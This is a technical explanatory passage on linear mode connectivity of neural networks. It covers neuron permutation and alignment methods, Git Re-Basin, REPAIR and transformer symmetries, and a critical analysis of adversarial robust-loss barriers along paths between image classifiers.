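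Frankle and colleagues also tested whether the barriers disappear only because copies that separate later have less time to drift apart. They restarted the learning-rate schedule for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 after the split and trained both copies for the full number of steps. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original test, so the shorter remaining training time does not explain why they disappear.

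### Swapping two units

Networks trained from different random initializations share no part of their training, and part of the loss barrier between them comes from the arbitrary order of their hidden units. A network with two ReLU units illustrates this.

Network A has two ReLU units. The first has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. The network's output is relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input. For example, x = 3 gives 3 − 0, and x = −3 gives 0 − 3. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order.

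| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | x |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average of A and reordered B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x |

On the line from A to B, the output at position t is (1 − 2t)²x. It falls to a quarter of the correct value a quarter of the way along, and to zero for every input at the midpoint. Swapping the two units of B leaves its output unchanged but makes its weights identical to A's, so the barrier disappears.

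The example also shows that two networks can be connected by a curve but not by a straight line. With only two units, every path between A and B has a barrier, as in the XOR problem. A spare third unit allows a curved path without a barrier, but the straight line still passes through the network that outputs zero.

In a larger network, reordering a layer means permuting the rows of its weight matrix and its biases, and then permuting the columns of the next layer's matrix in the same way:

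Wₗ′ = PWₗ, bₗ′ = Pbₗ, Wₗ₊₁′ = Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ

P is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The second change cancels the first, so the outputs stay the same. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a figure of 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. Random initialization largely determines which ordering a training run reaches.

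Permutations can also matter for curved paths. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks, which have no activation function, with invertible weight matrices. Invertible matrices form two connected sets, one with positive determinants and one with negative determinants, and any continuous path between the two sets passes through a matrix that is not invertible. Swapping two hidden units changes the sign of the determinant, so any two zero-loss networks of this kind can be connected after a suitable reordering, provided the hidden layers have at least two units. The networks (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) in the two-weight example have only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to swap.

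### Aligning neurons before training a curve

To reorder two real networks, one has to find out which units correspond. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, do this by comparing how the units respond to the same images, using a matching method from earlier work by Li and colleagues. Starting with the first hidden layer, the algorithm runs as follows:

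1. Pass a sample of training images through both networks and record the activation of every unit in the layer.
2. Rescale each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and compute the correlation between every unit in the first network and every unit in the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This is an assignment problem, like giving each of n workers a different job, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.
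4. Permute the second network's weights into the matching order, both in this layer and on the input side of the next.
5. Move to the next layer and repeat.

For networks A and B above, with x = 1 and x = −1 as the sample, A's first unit has activations 1 and 0, and B's first unit has 0 and 1, so their correlation is −1. The correlation between A's first unit and B's second is +1. Keeping the order gives a total correlation of −2 and swapping gives +2, so the algorithm swaps the units.

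In a ResNet, shortcut connections add the outputs of one layer to those of a later one, unit by unit, so the connected layers must share a permutation. Tatro and colleagues therefore average these layers' correlation matrices and solve one assignment problem for all of them. The procedure takes little compute compared with training a curve. On CIFAR-100, samples of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images all gave the same alignment.

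Tatro and colleagues then trained Bézier curves between the networks, both with and without alignment. The table gives the lowest test accuracy on each curve, averaged over three pairs of networks. TinyTen is a narrow ten-layer convolutional network, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy at the ends | Lowest, unaligned curve | Lowest, aligned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
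| TinyTen | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| TinyTen | CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 53.2% | 57.7% |
| TinyTen | Tiny ImageNet | 34.2% | 30.0% | 33.7% |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-100 | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| ResNet32 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.2% | 45.2% | 48.8% |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-100 | 73.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Tiny ImageNet | 51.6% | 48.7% | 51.4% |

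Alignment removes most of the dip in every case. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, the worst network on the curve improves from 89.1% to 92.2%, less than a point below the ends. The aligned curves also train faster. For TinyTen on CIFAR-100, they reach the final training accuracy of the unaligned curve about 100 epochs earlier, out of 250. (Tatro and colleagues also align adversarially trained networks, where the robust loss is the quantity of interest.)

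On the unaligned curves, the network at the midpoint was mostly aligned with the endpoints, although the endpoints were not aligned with each other. Curve training therefore seems to do some of the matching itself, and aligning the endpoints first gives it a better start.

Tatro and colleagues also tried to improve on the correlation method by alternately optimising the permutation and the curve. This brought almost no gain when they started from the aligned order, and it raised the worst accuracy of ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 only to 89.9% when they started from the original order. The correlation method thus finds a permutation that is hard to improve by small changes, though a much better one could exist.

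The paper also contains a theorem, but the case for alignment rests on the experiments. The theorem gives one upper bound for the average loss on the best unaligned curve and another for the best aligned curve, and shows that the aligned bound is never higher. The actual losses could still be in the opposite order. For example, bounds of 3 without alignment and 2 with it are compatible with actual losses of 0.1 and 0.2. The theorem doesn't bound the highest loss on the curve. It also assumes a plain feed-forward network and a matching rule that minimises the squared distance between the units' values before the activation function, whereas the experiments maximise the correlation of the values after it, because this worked better.

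### The single-basin conjecture and Git Re-Basin

Since reordering neurons makes the curves so much flatter, it might make them unnecessary. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that almost all sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can have their units reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them, which would place the reordered networks in a single basin.

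Their own evidence was limited. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, they showed linear connectivity only for a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST. They also found that the barriers between independently trained networks looked statistically like those between random reorderings of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also be true if every network had a barrier to every other, with no common basin at all. A stronger test is to find the permutation and measure the line, for which *Git Re-Basin* offers three methods:

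- Activation matching pairs units by their responses to training images, almost exactly as Tatro and colleagues do.
- Weight matching looks for the ordering that brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible, and it needs no data. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes. This took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet-50.
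- The straight-through method learns the ordering by training, with the loss at the midpoint of the line as its objective. It gives the best results but takes far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width, but the barrier shrank as the networks became wider and reached zero for very wide ones. This was the first straight line without a barrier between independently trained ResNets. For two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that matching would work better on wider networks there too.

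Finding an ordering that keeps the loss low along the line is direct evidence for the conjecture, since anyone can check the loss there. Failing to find one proves little, because no search can cover all 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width.

Showing that pairs of networks can be connected does not establish that all networks can be reordered into a single basin. If networks B and C are each reordered to match A, the conjecture requires the reordered B and C to be connected to each other as well. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence supports only the weaker claim that each pair has some permutation that connects it, and this permutation may differ from pair to pair. The paper offers some first evidence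 for the stronger claim, as the barriers among three networks at once fell as the networks became wider.

### Collapsing activations

Matching often fails in deep networks even when it finds sensible pairs. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) cites a method by Singh and Jaggi that can match one unit to a weighted mixture of several. With this method, accuracy on the line between two ResNet-18 networks still fell to 77% on CIFAR-10, although both networks had more than 93% accuracy.

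Jordan and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the signals inside the averaged network. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two matched units in the first layer, before the activation function. If both have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the unit in the averaged network has the variance:

Var( (X₁ + X₂)/2 ) = (0.5 + 0.5ρ) · Var(X₁)

For perfectly matched units, ρ = 1 and the variance is unchanged. In practice, matched units have a correlation of about 0.4, which reduces the variance by 30%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the reduction would be expected to compound in later layers, and measurements agree. In the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance was less than a tenth of its normal level. In an averaged network with 35 layers, the final activations hardly changed from one input to another, so the network could no longer tell images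 apart.

The correction, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts the values of each unit or channel so that their mean and standard deviation match those interpolated from the two endpoints. At the midpoint, it multiplies a first-layer unit's deviations from the mean by about 1.2 when ρ = 0.4. Applied after alignment, REPAIR lowered the barrier between ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%, and the barrier between ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%. It reduced barriers by 60% to 100% across many architectures and tasks.

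Strictly speaking, these corrected networks no longer lie on the straight line. The rescaling is equivalent to changing the weights differently at each point, so the corrected path bends slightly. The bend comes from a simple formula and requires no trained control point, but the result is a little weaker than linear connectivity in the original sense.

This also explains why the type of normalisation matters. The wide ResNets in *Git Re-Basin* use layer normalisation, which recomputes its statistics for every input. The ResNet-50 networks use batch normalisation, so Ainsworth and colleagues had to collect new statistics after averaging, as one does for networks on a curve.

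### When matching fails

Width and depth have opposite effects. As Jordan and colleagues summarise the earlier findings, the barrier between aligned networks falls as they get wider and rises sharply as they get deeper. Ainsworth and colleagues list several other cases in which their methods fail:

- networks in the early stages of training
- VGG networks trained on MNIST
- simple MNIST networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with too low a learning rate, or by Adam with too high a learning rate
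- ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with unusually few permutation symmetries

In some cases, no permutation can remove the barrier between two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks that detect whether one input is negative and another is positive. Both have two hidden layers of two units each, and both solve the task perfectly. Network A tests the second input in its first layer and the first input in its second layer, while network B does the tests in the reverse order. All four possible orderings of the units leave a barrier, because permutations can't move a computation from one layer to another. The weights were chosen by hand, so the example does not contradict a conjecture about trained networks. But it shows that linear connectivity depends on which solutions training tends to find, as well as on the network's design.

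Another approach is to make matching unnecessary by giving each unit a fixed identity before training. One way is to set some of a layer's weights to fixed random values shared across runs. Units are then no longer interchangeable, and independently trained networks sometimes connect in a straight line without alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works only sometimes.

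Their explanation is that real data vary in far fewer directions than a layer has inputs. A unit that receives no input from one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Two units with different fixed weights may therefore still compute the same functions on the data, and their roles can differ between training runs. Whether this happens depends on how large the trainable weights must be for a given unit to compute a given feature. Training favours small weights, so if exchanging roles would require much larger ones, it tends to produce the same assignment every time. Permutations of the units are thus only the simplest kind of symmetry, and others may exist only for the inputs that the network receives.

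### Transformers

In transformers, reordering hidden units is not enough. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes to the weights that leave the outputs unchanged. Each layer has several attention heads, which control how much information to take from other parts of the input. The layer adds their contributions together, so their order doesn't matter. The residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results, carries information between layers. Rotating this list as a vector and adjusting all the weights that read from it and write to it leaves the network's function unchanged, provided its normalisation layers are first rewritten slightly. There are infinitely many rotations, and in general a permutation cannot undo them.

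Theus and colleagues start from weight matching, which estimates a permutation for each layer's units and heads and a single rotation for the residual stream. They then refine these transformations by training them to minimize the loss of networks near the middle of the line. The endpoints keep their original functions throughout. The table shows the loss barrier on test data for small image transformers and small GPT-2-type language models, all with six layers.

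| Method | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Training hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found, and most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

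The image transformers are fully linearly connected, and the language models nearly are. Their loss barrier of 0.41 corresponds to a perplexity about 1.5 times the level expected from the endpoints. These language models are also tiny compared with those in use today, so the result is little evidence about whether larger ones would connect. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to networks that send each input through only some of their parts.

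### Whether connected networks compute in the same way

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. For example, one might recognise a cow by its shape and another by the grass behind it. Lubana and colleagues (2023) introduced the term mechanistic mode connectivity for the question of how the paths between networks relate to the features they rely on. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), this line of work found that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected.

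This can hold only after the order of the units has been taken into account. Networks A and B in the swapping example use the same two units but still have a barrier between them. A barrier that remains after alignment may arise because the two networks use different features, because the search missed a good permutation, or because the activations collapsed.

Juneja and colleagues (2022) use linear connectivity as a sign of a network's generalisation strategy, the kind of rule it applies to new examples. Ainsworth and colleagues cite their work for the finding that linear connectivity does not always hold even when networks are fine-tuned (trained further from an already trained network). The experiments by Frankle and colleagues therefore do not show that a long shared history guarantees a straight connection, only that it makes one likely.

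A low barrier does not prove that two networks work alike. Garipov and colleagues found that their low-loss curves pass through networks with different predictions. A low barrier on a straight line between aligned networks suggests similarity more strongly, because averaging the weights works best when the matched units have similar functions. However, the correlation between matched units is typically 0.4, which is far from a perfect match.

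Measuring a barrier on ordinary images also can't distinguish features that are equally useful on those images. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, for example, the classifier that relies on the strong feature and the one that averages the weak features both do well on clean inputs, but only the first withstands an attack.

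## Adversarial robustness along a path trained on clean data

The curves described so far keep the loss low on unmodified images. To find out whether they also keep it low under attack, one takes a finished curve, attacks the networks at several points along it, and compares their losses. Let R(w) be the robust loss of a network with weights w, that is, its average loss after the worst permitted attack on every image. The robust loss barrier of a path is the ordinary loss barrier with R in place of L:

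B(φ) = max over t of [ R(φ(t)) − (1 − t)·R(w₁) − t·R(w₂) ]

Subtracting the interpolated value matters most when only one endpoint is robust. Suppose the robust loss is 2 at an adversarially trained network and 8 at an ordinary one. If the loss rises linearly from 2 to 8 along a path, the path has no barrier, although the networks along it become more vulnerable. If the loss is 7 at the midpoint, where the interpolated value is 5, the barrier is at least 2.

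Experiments estimate R by the loss that PGD reaches, which is only a lower bound at each point. The barrier is a difference between such values, so a weak attack can make the measured barrier too low or too high. It is too high if PGD comes closer to the true maximum in the middle of the path than at the ends.

### The evasion experiment

Zhao and colleagues measured robust loss along curves between VGG networks with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They connected three pairs of networks:

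- two ordinary networks
- one ordinary and one adversarially trained network (the mixed pair)
- two adversarially trained networks

The experiment ran as follows:

1. Train the endpoints independently. Adversarial training used PGD with ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.
2. Connect them with a quadratic Bézier curve, and train its control point for 100 epochs on the whole training set, using the cross-entropy loss on unmodified images.
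3. Take the nine networks at t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
4. Attack each network separately on the whole test set, again with ten PGD steps at 8/255, and record the average loss.

The clean loss had no barrier for any of the pairs. For the mixed pair, it was higher towards the adversarially trained end, as expected from that network's higher clean error. The robust loss had a barrier between the endpoints for all three pairs, and it was more pronounced for the mixed pair and the adversarially trained pair than for the ordinary pair. Zhao and colleagues mention only the mixed pair in their abstract, but the other two results are just as important for interpreting the barrier.

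The barrier between two ordinary networks has little practical meaning. Such networks misclassify almost every image under this attack, and the cross-entropy loss keeps growing as wrong predictions become more confident. A loss of 5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7%, and a loss of 8 means 0.03%, but the image is misclassified in both cases.

Between two adversarially trained networks, the barrier means that the path loses robustness. The networks inside the curve have about the same clean loss as the endpoints but are easier to attack, and someone who chose one by its clean accuracy would not notice. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a clean-trained path contains essentially no network more robust than its adversarially trained endpoints.

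Ten-step PGD is a weak attack by current standards, but for this pair a stronger attack would probably not remove the barrier. Athalye and colleagues judged that adversarial training with PGD does not rely on gradient masking, so PGD should measure robustness fairly accurately at the endpoints. If masking occurs anywhere, it is more likely in the middle of the curve, where it would hide some of the vulnerability and make the barrier look smaller than it is.

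The small number of networks is a more serious limitation. The evasion results come from a single architecture, and the paper's only repeated experiment, which used ten separately trained curves, was on backdoors. The ordinary VGG networks were also fairly weak, with clean accuracies of 88% and 86%, compared with about 93% for the VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues connected.

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the evasion experiment on CIFAR-100, again with VGG. They found a barrier in robust loss but not in clean loss, both between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. They did not test a pair of adversarially trained networks because adversarial training worked less well on this dataset, so the CIFAR-100 results do not cover the pair for which the barrier matters most.

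A later experiment with a different architecture provides some support. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) trained a curve on clean data between two PreResNet110 networks, one adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ limit and the other under an ℓ2 limit. Networks on the curve had high loss and low accuracy under both kinds of attack. This does not exactly repeat the earlier experiment, because the two endpoints had learned to resist different perturbations.

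### Why clean loss can stay flat while robust loss rises

A classifier with two weights is enough to produce a robust barrier. With weights (1, u), it gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score x₁ + ux₂, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−margin)).

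For the input (1, 0) with label +1, the weight u has no effect on the score because x₂ is zero, so the clean margin is 1 for every u. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the worst change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and moves x₂ by 0.1 against the sign of u, which leaves a margin of 1 − 0.1(1 + |u|).

| u | Clean margin | Clean loss | Margin under attack | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
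| 0 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The attack succeeds at u = 10, although the classifier does exactly as well on the clean input as it did at u = 0.

Suppose that a path's two endpoints both have u = 0 and differ only in weights that do not affect this input. If the path is a Bézier curve whose control point has u = 8, then u = 16t(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 4 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. The clean loss is constant along the curve, and the robust barrier is 0.474 − 0.341 = 0.133.

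Clean training does not correct this. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to u is proportional to x₂, which is zero, so the control point's value of u does not change. If training used the attacked input instead, the gradient at the midpoint would be about 0.038, and each step would lower u.

The second input stands for any direction in which the training images hardly vary, and natural images have many such directions. The clean loss is a poor measure of how strongly a network responds to changes along them.

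With real data, clean training may even favour a non-robust path. For example, in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a control point trained on clean data would tend to use the weak features because they improve clean accuracy, even if neither endpoint used them.

The shape of the hill also fits this explanation. The endpoints' coefficients in the Bézier formula add up to 82% of the total at t = 0.1 but only 50% at t = 0.5, and the clean-trained control point supplies the rest. Networks near the ends should therefore keep most of the endpoints' robustness, while those near the middle should lose the most.

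### Robust loss and the curvature around an image

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a property of the networks that would explain the barrier. They chose the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values of an image. It describes how the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. (The more familiar Hessian, taken with respect to the weights, describes how sharp a minimum is in weight space.) The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most strongly. If the slope at the image is zero, moving a small distance r in that direction raises the loss by about λr²/2.

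For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has more than nine million entries. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue without computing every entry. It starts with an arbitrary direction, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian and rescales the result to length one. The direction gradually turns towards the one with the strongest curvature. Each multiplication requires only ordinary gradient computations. Zhao and colleagues continued until the relative error was below 0.0001.

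The eigenvalue and the robust loss rose and fell together along the curves, with a high Pearson correlation for all three CIFAR-10 pairs and both CIFAR-100 pairs. The eigenvalue did not necessarily follow the error rates on clean or attacked images.

The paper offers a theoretical explanation, called Proposition 1, for this correlation. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, H the input Hessian, and v the direction of its largest eigenvalue. The proposition has three premises:

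- The clean loss on the image is the same for every network on the path.
- Near the image, slope and curvature are enough to describe the loss: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.
- The gradient points almost exactly along v. The number c, which is the absolute cosine of the angle between them, is close to 1.

The conclusion is that, as c approaches 1, the robust loss along the path becomes a linear function of λ. The proof assumes that the attacker moves a distance ε in the direction of the gradient. Substituting this perturbation into the approximation gives:

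R ≈ L + ε‖g‖ + (ε²/2)·(curvature along g)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Zhao and colleagues compare this expression for two neighbouring networks on the path. The clean losses cancel by the first premise, and the gradient lengths cancel by a lemma in the paper. Only the curvature term remains. When c = 1, the curvature along g is exactly λ.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is a stronger claim than mode connectivity. The average loss stays nearly constant along a low-loss curve, but the networks on the curve make different predictions, so the losses on some individual images must change. For the mixed pair, even the average loss changes, because the adversarially trained network does worse on clean images.

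The second premise can fail badly for confident networks. In the two-weight example, setting u = 10 and multiplying both weights by ten gives (10, 100). The clean margin is now 10, so the slope and curvature at the clean input are tiny. The quadratic approximation puts the loss under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 at about 0.003. But the attack lowers the margin to −1, so the actual loss is 1.31. Well-trained networks are often this confident on their training images.

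For the third premise, Zhao and colleagues cite measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that c is usually large in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But a large c may not be enough. If c = 0.9 and the loss has no downward curvature, the curvature along the gradient can be anywhere from 81% to 100% of λ. One network could therefore have a λ 10% higher than another's but less curvature along the gradient.

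The proof also uses a different perturbation from the experiment. It moves the input along the gradient, which is the best first-order attack under an ℓ2 limit. The experiment uses an ℓ∞ limit, under which the best first-order attack moves every colour value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The paper argues that the result extends to other norms because correlation does not depend on scale, but taking signs also changes the perturbation's direction.

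The most serious problem is the lemma. Its proof starts from the equality L(w + Δw, x) = L(w, x), meaning that two neighbouring networks have the same loss on an image x, and differentiates both sides with respect to x. This step is valid only if the equality also holds for all inputs close to x, but the first premise provides it only at x itself. Two functions can have the same value at a point and different slopes there, as t and 2t do at t = 0.

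In the two-weight example, the clean loss is 0.313 for every u, but the length of the input gradient is 0.27 at u = 0 and 1.11 at u = 4. More data of the same kind would not help, because the clean loss is the same for every u on any input of the form (s, 0). This fixes the slope of the loss only along that line of inputs, and the attack works by moving off the line.

In this example, the gradient term, which the lemma removes, is larger than the curvature term. The example otherwise suits the proposition well, since the clean loss is constant and c is exactly 1. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, which matches the perturbation in the proof, the robust loss rises by 0.101, from 0.341 at u = 0 to 0.442 at u = 4. The gradient term accounts for 0.084 of this increase and the curvature term for 0.016.

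Strengthening the first premise does not fix the proof. If all networks on the path had the same loss throughout a neighbourhood of each image, their gradients would be equal, as the lemma requires, but so would their Hessians. The approximation would then give every network the same robust loss, and there would be no barrier to explain. One could instead assume that the gradient length stays constant while the curvature changes. This is logically possible, but it is a claim about real networks that does not follow from mode connectivity.

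### What the correlation supports without the proof

The measured correlation stands whether or not the proof works, and there is a simpler explanation for it. In a ReLU network, the class scores are a linear function of the image as long as no unit switches on or off. Let J be the matrix that describes how strongly each score responds to each colour value, p the list of predicted probabilities, and y the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient and Hessian are then:

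g = Jᵀ(p − y) and H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The gradient and the Hessian both depend on J. If the probabilities stay the same and every response doubles, the gradient doubles and the Hessian quadruples. So a network that responds strongly to small changes in its input tends to have a steep slope, high curvature and high robust loss. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalue rises from 0.20 to 3.34 as u goes from 0 to 4, although the slope causes most of the damage.

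A high correlation cannot separate the effects of slope and curvature. If a quantity rises and falls smoothly along a path, its square does the same. For instance, the nine values of t(1 − t) at t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 have a correlation of 0.99 with their squares. The curvature could therefore correlate almost perfectly with the robust loss even if the slope were the only cause of the barrier. Measuring the gradient length at the same nine points would help tell the two effects apart.

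The eigenvalue and PGD both use derivatives of the loss near the image, so the eigenvalue is not an independent check on PGD. If these derivatives vanish, as they do in a network with gradient masking, both measurements can make the network look robust when it isn't. The correlation does support the more limited claim that networks in the middle of these curves respond more sharply to small input changes than the networks at the ends.

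### The barrier as evidence for "no free lunch"

Zhao and colleagues interpret the barrier in the mixed pair as geometric evidence for the "no free lunch" hypothesis, which holds that adversarial robustness always involves a trade-off. They reason that the robust loss has a barrier between the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one, even though the clean loss does not.

As with ordinary loss, a barrier on one path does not prove that every path between the two networks has one. The evidence is especially weak here because the curve was not trained to reduce robust loss. In the two-weight example, the curve through u = 4 has a robust barrier of 0.133 and a curve that keeps u at zero has none, yet both do equally well on the clean training objective.

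The other two pairs also count against this interpretation. If a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness caused the barrier, one would expect it only where the endpoints differ in robustness. But it also appears between two ordinary networks, and it is clearly visible between two adversarially trained ones, which have already lost whatever clean accuracy must be given up for robustness. Training the control point on clean data explains all three barriers without any such conflict.

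Part of the barrier may also come from the arbitrary order of the hidden units, to which Tatro and colleagues attribute most of the robust barrier between adversarially trained networks. But they trained their curves on adversarial examples, so their result does not show how reordering the units would affect the barrier along a curve trained on clean data.

The evidence for a special obstacle in the mixed pair is somewhat better. When Zhao and colleagues trained the paths on adversarial examples, the barrier disappeared for the other two pairs but remained for this one. They tested only a single trained path for the pair, however, so a better one may still exist.

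Even a proof that every path between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network has a robust barrier would not establish that networks must lose clean accuracy to become robust. The "no free lunch" hypothesis is about which combinations of clean and robust accuracy any network can achieve. A third network with high clean and high robust accuracy could exist elsewhere in weight space, even if a barrier separates the first two.

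A trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can exist without a barrier in the robust loss. In a task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, where this trade-off is provably unavoidable, the robust solution and the one more accurate on clean inputs are both linear classifiers. With the logistic loss, the robust loss of a linear classifier is a convex function of its weights, since the maximum of convex functions is convex. The robust loss on the straight line between the two classifiers therefore never exceeds the linear interpolation of its endpoint values, so no barrier separates them.

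Conversely, reordering the hidden units of a robust network can put a high barrier on the straight line between the original and reordered networks, although they are equally accurate and robust.

The adversarially trained endpoint has higher clean error, which is more direct evidence of a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. This evidence concerns the results of current training methods, and the shape of the path between the networks adds little to it.

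### Connected inputs and connected perturbations

Two other lines of work use the term "mode connectivity" for paths between inputs, with the weights held fixed. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) looked for low-loss paths between pairs of images that a network confidently assigns to the same class. They started with the straight blend of the two images, altered the blended image with the highest loss until its loss was low, and connected it to both originals. This worked in every case they examined. The loss rose more on straight lines to adversarial examples than on those between real images. Between 5,000 pairs of real ImageNet images, it peaked on average 1.00 above that of the higher-loss image. When one of the two was an adversarial example, it peaked 5.19 above. A detector based on this difference identified 93.7% of cases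 correctly for one advanced attack on CIFAR-10 but only 69.8% for FGSM, and Vrabel and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know about it. They conjecture that high dimension alone connects almost all inputs with similar outputs, even in untrained networks. Their proof sketch uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells form a connected route. It treats neighbouring regions of input space as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

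*MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) connects perturbations rather than network weights. The method runs PGD twice to find two successful perturbations, joins them with a Bézier curve, and trains the curve's control point to keep the loss high, so that every perturbation on the curve still fools the network. For a single image under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits, all the sampled points did so, although on ImageNet a straight line worked just as well. When each perturbation had to fool the network on two images of the same class, 98.9% of the points on the trained curves succeeded under the ℓ∞ limit, compared with 35.0% on straight lines. Each setting had only 25 cases, all using pictures of cats and dogs. A connected set of successful perturbations helps the attacker, whereas a low-loss path in weight space gives the defender more networks to choose from. Neither kind of input path shows whether two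 robust networks can be joined without losing robustness, because the network never changes.

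## Paths trained on adversarial examples

The control point of a clean-trained path never meets an attacked image, so nothing in its training keeps the robust loss down. The obvious remedy is to attack the networks on the path while training it. Zhao and colleagues did this in an appendix to their paper, replacing the loss on unmodified images with the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

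min over θ of E over t [ max over permitted δ of L(φ(t), x + δ, y) ]

This is the adversarial training problem, except that the attacker targets a network at a random position on the path, and the trainer adjusts only the control point θ because the endpoints w₁ and w₂ are fixed.

### Training the control point under attack

Each update adds an attack to the loop for a clean-trained path:

1. Draw a random t between 0 and 1, and load the weights φ(t) into the network.
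2. Attack a batch of training images with PGD while these weights stay fixed.
3. Update θ as before, but use the gradient of the loss on the attacked images, treating the perturbations as fixed.

Each value of t gives a different network with different weaknesses, so the attack has to run from scratch at each update. With the ten PGD steps that Zhao and colleagues used in adversarial training, an update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

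In the two-weight classifier from the previous section, each such update lowers the control point's u, and the robust barrier disappears as u approaches zero.

### Results for the three pairs

Zhao and colleagues trained paths on adversarial examples for the same three kinds of network pairs as before, again with VGG on CIFAR-10. They found no robust barrier between two adversarially trained networks or between two ordinary ones, citing the small variation in loss along the path and a flat attack success rate (the share of attacked images that fool the network). The barrier remained between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian still correlated strongly with the robust loss in all three cases.

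A path with nearly constant robust loss connects the two robust networks, so the barrier on the clean-trained path does not mean that they lie in separate robust regions. Clean training does not minimize robust loss, so it need not find this path.

The result for two ordinary networks is harder to interpret. The networks at t = 0 and t = 1 misclassify almost every attacked image, regardless of the control point. Yet Zhao and colleagues describe the attack success rate as flat and relatively low along the whole path. This can be true only of the interior, with robustness rising steeply just inside each end. Such a rise is possible because the control point already contributes to the weights at t = 0.1. The robust loss would then form a valley between two high ends, with no barrier because it stays below the value interpolated between them.

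### A conflicting result for robust pairs

Tatro and colleagues trained the same kind of path on CIFAR-100 later in 2020, using TinyTen, ResNet32 and GoogLeNet. Clean and robust accuracy both dipped along paths between adversarially trained networks whose hidden units kept their original order. Aligning the units before training the path removed or greatly reduced the dip in clean accuracy and made the dip in robust accuracy much smaller.

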